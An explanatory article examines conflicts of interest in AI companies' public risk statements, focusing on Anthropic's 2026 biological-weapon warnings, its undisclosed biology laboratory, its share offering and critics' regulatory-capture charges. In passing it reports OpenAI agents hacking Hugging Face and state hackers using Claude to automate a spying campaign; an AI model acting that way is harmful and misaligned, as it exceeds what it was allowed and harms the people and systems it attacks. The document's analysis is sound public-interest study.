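# Conflicts of interest in AI companies' public statements about the risks of their own products

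## What a conflict of interest is, and what AI companies stand to gain or lose by talking about risk

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence are also the main source of public information about its dangers. They run most of the tests, hold the records of how people use their models, and choose what to publish. They also sell the models, raise money from investors and lobby over the laws that will govern them, so what they say about risk can help or harm them considerably. Much of the debate about these statements concerns Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of language models. Former employees of its rival OpenAI founded it in 2021, and it has warned of catastrophe ever since, while building the technology it warns about. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026.

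Critics say companies in this position have a conflict of interest. The phrase usually means something narrower than an accusation of lying, though it can sound like one.

### The definition from medicine

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where a doctor who prescribes a drug may also take money from its maker. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, published in a medical journal, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) described conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain (quoted in Spevick (2003), *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on Thompson's work but defined a conflict as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of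 undue influence (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*). The change matters because "tends to" could be read as claiming that the influence usually happens, whereas the committee says explicitly that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone.

Secondary interests include money, recognition, promotion and favours to friends. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, and the committee does not claim that it corrupts more than the others. Most secondary interests are legitimate within limits, but they become a problem when they influence a decision more than they should. Research cited by the committee suggests that this can happen even with small gifts, and without the person noticing.

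The committee argues that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a person was honest, and that the motives behind an institution's decisions are even harder to read than an individual's. Judging a decision by its results does not work well either, because most of the people it affects lack the expertise, and the experts may find out only after the damage is done. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it. Doctors had given much the same assurance, and the committee replied that it misses the point because the conflict lies in the circumstances, which good intentions do not change.

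The definition does not fit companies perfectly. The idea of a conflict of interest grew out of the law on people who act on someone else's behalf, such as trustees, and a doctor similarly owes loyalty to the patient. An ordinary company owes the public no such loyalty, so arguably it has no primary interest for profit to distort. But a company takes on something close to a primary interest when it asks governments and the public to rely on its judgement that a model is safe.

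Anthropic has also written a public purpose into its charter. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, states the purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty to balance is weaker than the medical rule, under which the primary interest should almost always come first. Anthropic acknowledges that defending against AI's harms is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*).

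Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote this text, which therefore has a conflict of interest by the same definition.

### Where companies talk about risk, and who can check

A safety statement is anything a company says in public about the dangers of its products or how it manages those dangers. Outsiders can check some of the main kinds much more thoroughly than others.

| Statement | Who writes it | Who can check it |
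|---|---|---|
| Executive essay | A chief executive or founder, often with help from staff | Anyone can examine the reasoning; only time tests the forecasts |
| System card (the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards) | The developer's research and safety staff | Outside testers, if the developer gives them access; others can repeat some tests on the released model, though not with its safeguards off |
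| Threat report (an account of how people have misused the models) | The company's own investigators | Hardly anyone outside, apart from agencies that the company briefs |
| Testimony | An executive, with lawyers and policy staff | Legislators, who can ask follow-up questions and request documents |
| Securities filing | Executives, lawyers and bankers | The regulator's staff, who review it without vouching for it; investors, who can sue |

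Threat reports are the hardest to check. The evidence is mostly users' conversations, which the company holds, so readers have to take most of a report on trust. Anthropic published a 154-page threat report on 10 September 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described it as the industry's first known admission of an overlap between AI misuse and biological weapons development.

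Companies also sometimes report their own failures. In a Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months while it ran 133 million chats with contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most of the press led instead with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. So a company can disclose a failure and few people may notice.

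A prospectus carries more legal weight than an essay. The State of AI, a trade publication, argues that talking about existential risk had few consequences for Anthropic until its managers had to list it, under legal liability, among the risk factors for prospective investors. That is a fair point, but a company that has listed a danger is also harder to sue if the danger comes about, so lawyers list nearly everything. Anthropic's risk factors fill over 90 pages, and that length alone is poor evidence of what its managers fear.

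Two readers of Anthropic's prospectus had very different impressions of it. A Hindustan Times article, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, ranked the prospectus among the wildest of the decade and picked out its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot" to look like a normal company. Both can be right, because the prospectus includes the warning but surrounds it with a great deal of boilerplate.

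### Which way the money pushes

Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. A one percent move in that price would change the founders' combined wealth by roughly $1.5 billion. Whether people with such stakes gain more by emphasizing risk or by playing it down depends on which commercial interest is at work.

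The desire for sales gives AI companies reasons both to publicize risks and to play them down. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon also implies that the model is very capable, so general alarm can work as advertising. But a specific test result can hurt sales if it delays a release. Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI tools, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so a delay quickly becomes expensive. Anthropic has warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress against competitors without similar constraints.

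Drug discovery gives Anthropic another reason to keep customers comfortable with AI in biology. In CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan expected a firm such as Eli Lilly to pay hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to make one drug 2 percent better. Anthropic therefore has a financial incentive to talk about cures and to say less about the harmful things the same skills could produce.

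The valuation matters most before a share offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, so its statements about risk from then until November, including the September threat report, reached people who might soon buy its shares. A company planning an offering has a reason to keep quiet about anything that could delay it or lower the price. It also has a reason to make large claims about the technology, some of which are frightening. Turner observes that Anthropic was asking investors to believe both that AI could cure diseases and that it could create biological weapons.

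In mid-September, when AI safety was all over the news, Primack's (2026) *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* reported that several sources still thought the company likely to go public in 2026. This counts against the assumption that frightening talk must scare investors off, though it hardly shows that such talk attracts them. Public shareholders may be less patient than the private ones were. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts could call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. That would give Anthropic a reason to say less about risk.

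Critics most often suspect that AI companies warn loudly about risk to shape regulation. If warnings lead to rules that only a rich company can afford to follow, the rules protect that company from competition. This would be regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes rules to serve itself. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to test for a set of catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, publish the results and answer to a government agency. The proposal's revenue and spending thresholds would cover Anthropic but exempt small firms, which weakens the simplest version of the critics' charge.

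Anthropic's record on safety bills is mixed. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed a far weaker one, SB 53. Speaking loudly about risk can also hurt a company politically. Stanciuc (2026) quotes Anthropic in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* as telling investors that its stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

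Liability mostly gives companies a reason to stay quiet about particular harms. A company that describes an injury its model caused gives plaintiffs an admission, and perhaps proof that it knew about the problem. General warnings carry much less of this danger and can even protect the company, as with the risk factors.

Talking publicly about risk helps AI companies recruit. The State of AI reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation, and that he considered the work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Such a reputation is valuable because researchers are scarce. But it also gives staff a standard to hold the company to, which makes empty warnings riskier than they look from outside.

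Staff shareholdings are the most personal of these interests, because the people who write or approve safety statements may own stock. Those who do generally benefit from whatever raises the share price, which gives them a reason to say less about a specific and costly problem. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity. They won't profit from those shares themselves, but the charity receives more when the price is higher, so an employee who cares about the cause still has a reason to care about the price.

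Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of these interests through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. But the founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### False, exaggerated, or true with something missing

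A conflict of interest can lead a company to make false statements, exaggerate, or disclose selectively. Suppose a company tests whether its model helps beginners grow a virus, and finds that it helps a little with two of the ten steps. If the company announces that the model gave no help, the statement is false. If it announces that anyone with a laptop can now start a pandemic, it exaggerates, because it claims more than its evidence supports. A company can exaggerate its safeguards in the same way. If the company reports the result accurately but does not mention that some customers have the model without any filters, it discloses selectively, which means saying true things while leaving out others that would change the audience's judgement.

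False statements, exaggerations and omissions require different proof. A single contrary fact can refute a false statement. To show exaggeration, a critic has to know what evidence the company had at the time, which the company often has not published. To show that an omission matters, a critic has to find the missing fact and argue that it was material, meaning that a reasonable reader would have judged the statement differently if told. An investor and a biosecurity official might well disagree about whether it was. Whether the law required the company to disclose the fact is a separate question.

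### Some terms from biology

Research or tools are dual use when they are useful for both medicine and weapons. Knowledge of how a virus enters human cells, for instance, can help a vaccine designer or an attacker.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as internet search. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training trying to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is a weaker claim than saying it had measured such uplift.

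A wet lab is a laboratory for physical experiments with biological or chemical material. CBS News reported that Anthropic operates one in San Francisco. A laboratory's biosafety level (BSL) is its grade of containment, which ranges from BSL-1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to BSL-4, for agents such as the Ebola virus.

### Three views of the companies' warnings

Some critics argue that companies exaggerate the dangers of their products because alarm brings them customers, investors and favourable rules. Others argue that companies talk freely about some risks but leave out those that would cost them money to disclose. Defenders of the companies hold that the warnings are sincere and often right, even when the company profits from giving them.

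## Anthropic's bioterrorism warnings and its biology laboratory

During 2026 Anthropic repeatedly warned that AI models, including its own, could help someone make a biological weapon. Over the same months it trained those models to be better at biology, sold them to drug companies and ran a laboratory it had not announced. Reuters and TechCrunch first reported the laboratory on 18 September, eight days after Anthropic published its threat report.

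Anthropic introduced the laboratory to the general public only after reporters had written about it. Several headlines presented this as concealment, but the company had already been promoting its biology business for almost a year, and a trade article about a conference in May mentions wet labs.

### What Anthropic warned about

Anthropic was worried about biological risks well before it had a biology laboratory. Its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models, tested Claude on problems that come up in virology experiments. Anthropic reported that Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year. The team added that language models could not yet do expert-level science on their own. It described biological knowledge as something the models picked up in training alongside everything else.

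When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it both promoted their use in biology and warned that they could be misused. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the company said its new technology had identified a bacterial protein that antibiotics might target. It also described promising work on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells, but warned that the same ability "in the wrong hands, could enable the design of dangerous viruses".

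Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), posted on 18 August, followed the same pattern. It described how well Claude could design proteins, then cautioned that without robust safeguards such research skills could help people develop bioweapons. Anthropic was therefore keeping protein design out of general access in Fable 5.

The warnings became more frequent in September. In the two weeks before the laboratory story, according to the Reuters report that Business Standard carried, Anthropic published its findings on biological misuse, some of its researchers warned of human extinction, and Amodei called for slower AI development. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is only loosely related to the biological warnings. Reuters summarized his fear as catastrophic damage from an AI more capable than the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging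 Face, a site where developers share AI models. That fear is mainly about software acting on its own. But Business Today's *AI driven drug discovery race* discussed the essay alongside the laboratory and moved from runaway agents to biological research within a few sentences, so its readers could easily have taken the essay for a warning about biology.

Journalists also differed on how much Anthropic had claimed in its threat report. Reuters wrote that Anthropic had found examples where its systems "could have been used toward" biological weapons development, and noted some scepticism. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* went further than describing a possible use, and said Anthropic had stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. Some of the alarm came from the press coverage, so Anthropic's own words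 are better evidence of whether the company exaggerates.

### The biology business

Anthropic openly sought customers in biology. On 20 October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, a package of its software for researchers and drug companies. Space Daily reported that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, whom Anthropic had hired a few months earlier to lead its biology work, told CNBC he wanted researchers to do "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work with Claude.

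The early users included Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, relayed the company's statement that Novo Nordisk had cut the time needed to prepare clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Buntz also reported that Claude scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, compared with 0.79 for people. That score is a selling point for drug companies, but it might concern a biosecurity official, since understanding protocols is part of what an untrained attacker lacks.

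In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a startup that R&D World described as eight people building AI tools to choose drug targets, design molecules and plan clinical trials. Media reports put the price at about $400 million in stock, or roughly $50 million per person. Anthropic confirmed the purchase but would not discuss the price.

The programme for a June event, Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026), listed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a member of Anthropic's board. It also listed senior executives of Bristol Myers Squibb and Genentech, both of which use Anthropic's tools. A director who runs a drug company has his own interest in how freely companies may use AI in biology. That is a conflict of interest by the definition from medicine, although nobody has reported that Narasimhan influenced a warning.

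Kauderer-Abrams explained the strategy most fully in May, at a synthetic biology conference in San Jose. He said most of the effort was going into training Claude to match or exceed human experts across biology and the life sciences. According to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), he said Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to have extensive biology training and that later models were getting much more.

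The Red Team had described biological knowledge almost as a by-product of general improvements to Anthropic's models. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was deliberately training its models in biology because customers would pay for it. Deliberate training doesn't make the warnings false, and arguably it makes the danger more likely. But a company has more control over the danger it warns about when it is working hard to produce the skill than when it merely discovers the skill in its models.

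In the same talk, Kauderer-Abrams acknowledged that the capabilities were dual use and argued that Anthropic needed to put as much work into safeguards as into building the capabilities themselves. He described classifiers, programs that screen requests for harmful intent, and access controls that the company was still developing.

At the June event Anthropic launched Claude Science, a research workbench that connects Claude to more than 60 scientific databases and tools, and announced that it would run its own drug programmes. Kauderer-Abrams said on stage that these would do preclinical work, the stage before trials in people, on conditions that drug companies did not find financially attractive. Majid, in *Anthropic launches AI tool to speed up drug discovery*, quotes him giving a reason more to do with software, which was "to build the right models, products and tools". The two aims are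 compatible, but the second means that Anthropic's own research also serves its main product.

In August Anthropic loosened some of the biology restrictions on Fable 5, which had been handing many biology questions over to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the update cut these handovers by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The company presented the change as mostly affecting everyday health and educational questions, such as understanding symptoms or lab results. Fewer unnecessary handovers help ordinary users and also make the product easier to sell.

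The protein results followed on 18 August, four days after Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had been off for its contractors. The company had asked Claude to design binders, small proteins that latch on to a chosen target protein, as many medicines do. Staff gave Claude a long prompt, internet access and a lot of computing power, then left it to work for one or two days with no further scientific guidance. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Of its 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, or about 27 percent, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic called typical. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein definitely worked.

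One of the targets was a surface protein of the Nipah virus. The protein cannot infect anyone by itself, so working with it is not work with a pathogen. Protein designers commonly use it as a benchmark, and a molecule that binds to it is the sort of molecule one would want for a treatment. The target could look alarming out of context because laboratories handle the virus itself at BSL-4, the highest biosafety level.

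Anthropic concluded that AI could speed up research by "reducing the expertise, cost, and time involved in scientific discovery". This closely resembles the mechanism in its warnings, in which a model supplies the expertise that an attacker lacks. The company's commercial and safety claims therefore depend partly on the same capability. If Claude can do weeks of a specialist's work from a prompt, the worry about misuse is more plausible, though designing a binder is far from making a weapon.

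In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a programme, developed with the US government, to give scientists access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities. Enrolment was to open "soon". Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that Mythos 5.1 had achieved a 50 percent hit rate with new binders. It had designed only a dozen molecules, so the figure is rough.

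### How the laboratory became known

Reuters learned of the laboratory from two people who spoke anonymously. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed it in an interview on 15 September, three days before the story was published. He described Anthropic's approach as typical of biotech companies, which do some experiments in their own facilities and send others to outside partners. He said the company was expanding its in-house work because it could do some things much faster itself. A spokesperson later clarified that the laboratory was not for drug discovery specifically, and declined to elaborate.

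According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog post that summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic also confirmed the laboratory's existence to TechCrunch but declined to give specifics about the work, and a few days later would not say how many months the laboratory had been open.

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic wanted Claude to direct robots in experiments with limited human intervention. There was already public evidence of that ambition. In *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, Forlini (2026) had reported on 27 August that the company was releasing a common standard for connecting AI to factory and laboratory equipment. Deutscher inferred that the new laboratory would use this standard and told readers that Claude would power its robots. Kauderer-Abrams was more cautious, describing "the very early innings" of automating lab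 work. The spokesperson said Anthropic considered human oversight essential for safety.

On 23 September, Anthropic introduced the laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company said it had formed a research group in the spring to find out whether general AI models could speed up basic discoveries in biology. The group explores large collections of DNA data with Claude, looks for unfamiliar protein families and tests its ideas in laboratory experiments. Anthropic had built a laboratory for this work and put everyone on one team, from those who train Claude in biology to those who run the experiments.

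The post also included the first public account of the laboratory's safety conditions. As Bot Mutiny quotes it, the laboratory works only at BSL-1 and BSL-2, does "not handle pathogens that can infect humans", and has human scientists do all of its lab work. Biologists use BSL-2 for ordinary work with human cells as well as for microbes that cause moderately serious disease in people, so a laboratory can work at BSL-2 without handling human pathogens. The viruses in the enzyme project infect bacteria.

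These are safety statements in the sense used earlier, and so far the company's word is the only support for them. Bot Mutiny found no outside oversight of the laboratory described in the post, though that isn't evidence that there was none. The arrangement on robots could also change. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that Amodei did not rule out Claude eventually operating lab equipment itself, with appropriate safeguards.

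### The enzymes, and who found them first

The laboratory's first announced result concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic had about 950 copies of Claude spend 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20 candidates. One copy of Claude found a string of short repeated DNA sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART and said that Claude had found it with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

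Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic said its first experiments suggest the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but it published the work as a preprint, before peer review. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeated sequences "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved in the work, told reporters that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

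A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their work, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and he said they had shared key findings with it in the process. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, and that his work had therefore partly guided Claude.

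Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point does not answer Mestre, who agrees that he had not published. The other two would answer him if true, but outsiders have no obvious way to confirm them. Both sides could be right, since Claude may have independently found what the Copenhagen group already knew. Amodei said that a Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes independent discovery easier to believe.

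The quarrel over credit shows that good news is subject to the same conflict of interest as warnings, though it has little to do with bioterrorism. Amodei cited the discovery in remarks to the UN Security Council on the day of the announcement, calling it preliminary and saying that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a clear reason to want investors to believe that Claude could make discoveries unaided.

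By 11 November Anthropic had presented another of the laboratory's findings, the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from prokaryotic cells (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria). In a separate project, Anthropic had also asked an internal research version of Claude to design proteins that attach to scorpion neurotoxins.

### How far Anthropic kept the laboratory quiet

Bot Mutiny made the strongest charge of non-disclosure, writing that the public had not been told about the laboratory until days before the 23 September announcement. Taken literally, this is probably wrong, because SynBioBeta's article about the May conference contains the sentence "It has opened wet labs to run its own basic research."

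That sentence is the reporter's wording rather than a quotation, so Kauderer-Abrams may have put it differently on stage. In the headline Anthropic is "building" wet labs, while in the text it is opening them. The article is undated, but it places the April purchase of Coefficient Bio "last month", which suggests it was written in May. A stored copy shows that it was online by 11 August, more than five weeks before Reuters published. The best reason to trust the sentence is the phrase "basic research", because Anthropic said in September that the laboratory's focus was fundamental biology and that it was not specifically for drug discovery. A reporter guessing at the laboratory's purpose in May, after a conversation about drug discovery, would more likely have guessed that it was for developing drugs.

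A second early article, Primetel's *Anthropic is rewriting the rules of drug discovery with Claude Science* (2026), dated 7 July, reports that Kauderer-Abrams revealed Anthropic was recruiting biologists and building wet labs. The wording is so close to SynBioBeta's headline that Primetel may have borrowed it, so the article should not count as independent confirmation.

Another hint was on Anthropic's science page, which by 4 July mentioned "internal research" in molecular biology, though this could have meant work on computers alone. Its job adverts were more revealing. One sought an expert in "protein and nucleic acid characterization", which usually involves handling physical samples. A competitor or a specialist journalist could have worked out that Anthropic was setting up a laboratory, but most people who read its warnings about bioweapons could not have been expected to.

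The August post on protein design is the most awkward item for Anthropic. In it, the company credited two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, with producing and testing Claude's designs. The company explained what a wet lab is but didn't mention its own, which was almost certainly running at the time. According to The Scientist magazine, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said it had operated the laboratory since the spring.

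But the omission looks fairly innocent, because no one has reported that Anthropic's in-house laboratory tested any of the designs. If it had, calling the tests independent would have been misleading. Adaptyv published its own account of testing the proteins in its automated wet lab, and it agrees with Anthropic's. Outside testing also makes the results more believable, so Anthropic had a good scientific reason to use it and to say so.

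It is also unclear who did the lab testing that Anthropic said, at the June launch, had validated Claude's idea about the bacterial protein. It could equally have been an outside partner or Anthropic's own laboratory. If it was Anthropic's laboratory, the company was advertising the laboratory's results three months before it acknowledged having one.

Some versions of the charge also suggest that Anthropic warned about biology while hiding that it worked in biology. Statements from May, June and August contradict this, because each time the company or its head of life sciences discussed the danger and the company's own biology projects on the same occasion. Those statements generally did not mention the laboratory. Whether that omission was material depends on what a reader wanted to know. The protein results were more useful than the laboratory's existence for judging whether Claude is good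 at biology, but a reader deciding how far to trust Anthropic as a neutral judge of biological risk might well have wanted to know about the laboratory.

Anthropic's reasons for staying quiet can only be inferred. Critics can point out that a seemingly secret laboratory is hard to reconcile with warnings about bioweapons. Another possible explanation is concern about customers. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's customers may worry that it will learn from their competing drug programmes, even though it walls off their data, and Kauderer-Abrams stressed that "we're not competing with pharma and biotech companies". A company in that position would rather not publicise a laboratory until it could show that the work didn't harm its clients. This motive is also commercial, so it doesn't clear Anthropic of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't involve hiding a danger from the public.

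The timing in September also suggests that Anthropic was about to end its silence anyway. It published a preprint with experimental results five days after the Reuters story, and it can hardly have done the experiments and written them up in that time. It may have refused to give TechCrunch details on 18 September only because it wanted to save the news for its own announcement. That would explain the last week or so of silence, but not the silence during the spring and summer.

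It is unclear how much the laboratory improves Claude's abilities in biology. Business Today wrote that such laboratories feed their results directly back into the models, but the Reuters story it was summarizing does not include that claim. Anthropic's statement that one team handles both the training and the experiments is better evidence of a connection, but it does not establish that laboratory data has made any released model more capable, let alone more dangerous.

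None of these outlets reported any harm, rule violations or work with human pathogens at the laboratory. The case against Anthropic concerns what it chose to announce and when. The table shows when each part of the story became public.

| Date | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Claude for Life Sciences and its drug-company users | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | The purchase of Coefficient Bio | The press; Anthropic confirmed the purchase but not the price |
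| May 2026 | Deliberate training of Claude in biology, and the dual-use problem it creates | Kauderer-Abrams, at a conference |
| Undated; online by 11 August 2026 | The opening of wet labs for basic research | SynBioBeta, in its reporter's words |
| June 2026 | New biology results, with a warning about dangerous viruses | Anthropic |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Science and the plan to run drug programmes | Anthropic |
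| By 4 July 2026 | "Internal research" in molecular biology | Anthropic, on its science page |
| 18 August 2026 | Protein designs that outside firms had tested, with a warning about bioweapons | Anthropic; Adaptyv described its own tests |
| September 2026 | A programme to give scientists access to advanced biology capabilities | Anthropic |
| 10 September 2026 | The threat report on misuse of its models | Anthropic |
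| 18 September 2026 | The existence of the laboratory | Reuters and TechCrunch, with Anthropic's confirmation |
| 23 September 2026 | The laboratory's purpose, biosafety levels, exclusion of human pathogens and first result | Anthropic |
| Late September 2026 | The Copenhagen group's earlier, unpublished work on the enzymes | Mestre |
| By 3 October 2026 | That the laboratory had been running since the spring | The Scientist, from the company |
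| By 11 November 2026 | A further finding, on vault particles | Anthropic |

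## The view that companies exaggerate risks for advantage

Critics were accusing Anthropic of exaggerating risks for profit long before reporters found its laboratory.

### The critics and their own stakes

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy work, had written in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

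Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in the kind of start-ups he said the rules were damaging. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made the same accusation for years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign, and a US senator responded by calling for urgent regulation. LeCun told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought the companies wanted regulation to eliminate open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had built its AI strategy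 on releasing such models. He has since founded a company that is betting on a different kind of AI from Anthropic's.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning group, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, many of which benefit from free models. In 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, so his financial interests now partly conflict.

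The laboratory drew new criticism in September 2026. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts a podcast with Sacks and was an early backer of the AI chip designer Groq, called Anthropic "the group behind such hits as 'We're All Going To Die'". He added that he did not recommend letting it build a wet lab, according to the conservative site RedState. His joke is hard to reconcile with the view that the dangers are exaggerated, since that view would give little reason to worry about a biology laboratory run by Anthropic.

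All four critics had money or jobs in businesses that strict AI rules could hurt. They have a conflict of interest in the same sense that Anthropic does, but these conflicts don't refute either the critics' claims or Anthropic's warnings.

The view that companies exaggerate risks for advantage is most persuasive when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Suppose a company's researchers sincerely disagree about how dangerous a model is. Executives choose which opinions to publicize, the alarming ones get more attention, and nobody inside has much reason to correct an overestimate that helps the business. Outsiders cannot easily correct it either, because the company holds most of the evidence. The public can end up with an exaggerated picture even if every employee believes what they say.

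### How a warning can pay

A company can advertise its model's abilities by warning about them, and people tend to believe a warning more readily than a boast because the company seems to be speaking against its own interest. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic repeatedly said its Mythos models had superhuman hacking skills and were too dangerous for the general public. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, in June 2026, potential customers had been hearing for two months how capable the underlying model was.

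Warnings can also lead to rules that burden competitors. Legislators who hear a warning need technical advice, and many of the people qualified to give it work for the companies. If the resulting law requires expensive tests and reports, a large company can spread the cost over far more revenue than a small one can. Anthropic's June proposal, however, would spare small firms this cost.

The argument about open-weight models is harder to answer. Anthropic can watch how people use Claude, close accounts and tighten its filters, because the model runs on computers it controls. A developer that has published its model can do none of this for the copies people have downloaded. Anthropic could routinely comply with a law requiring such controls, but the developer of an open model would find it nearly impossible. Start-ups exempt from the law could still suffer if they had built their products on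 that model. But if a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer's inability to withdraw it would be a good reason for strict rules.

Restricting access can make a product more desirable. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 launch partners through a programme called Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before hackers did. It then added about 40 more companies. Herrera and Nolan describe foreign governments and businesses "clamoring for access", and Anthropic later gave the US government a list of 111 more organizations that were to get the model. A bank that hears other banks have such a model has an obvious reason to want it too. Such scarcity helps a seller whether or not the seller planned it, and a sensible plan to let defenders go first would also create it.

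Fable 5's restrictions drew a similar suspicion. Alberto (2026), in *Kayfable*, notes that Anthropic's safeguards sent questions about AI research and distillation, as well as cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers, which mainly threatens the better model's owner. The Next Web (2026) reported that critics saw "less principle than protectionism" in the restrictions and pointed out that Anthropic had trained Claude on copyrighted text it had scraped. Restricting distillation protects Anthropic's business, but it may also protect the public, because a copy can have a model's abilities without its safeguards. When a company describes both commercial and protective restrictions as safety measures, it is harder to tell which purpose the company has in mind.

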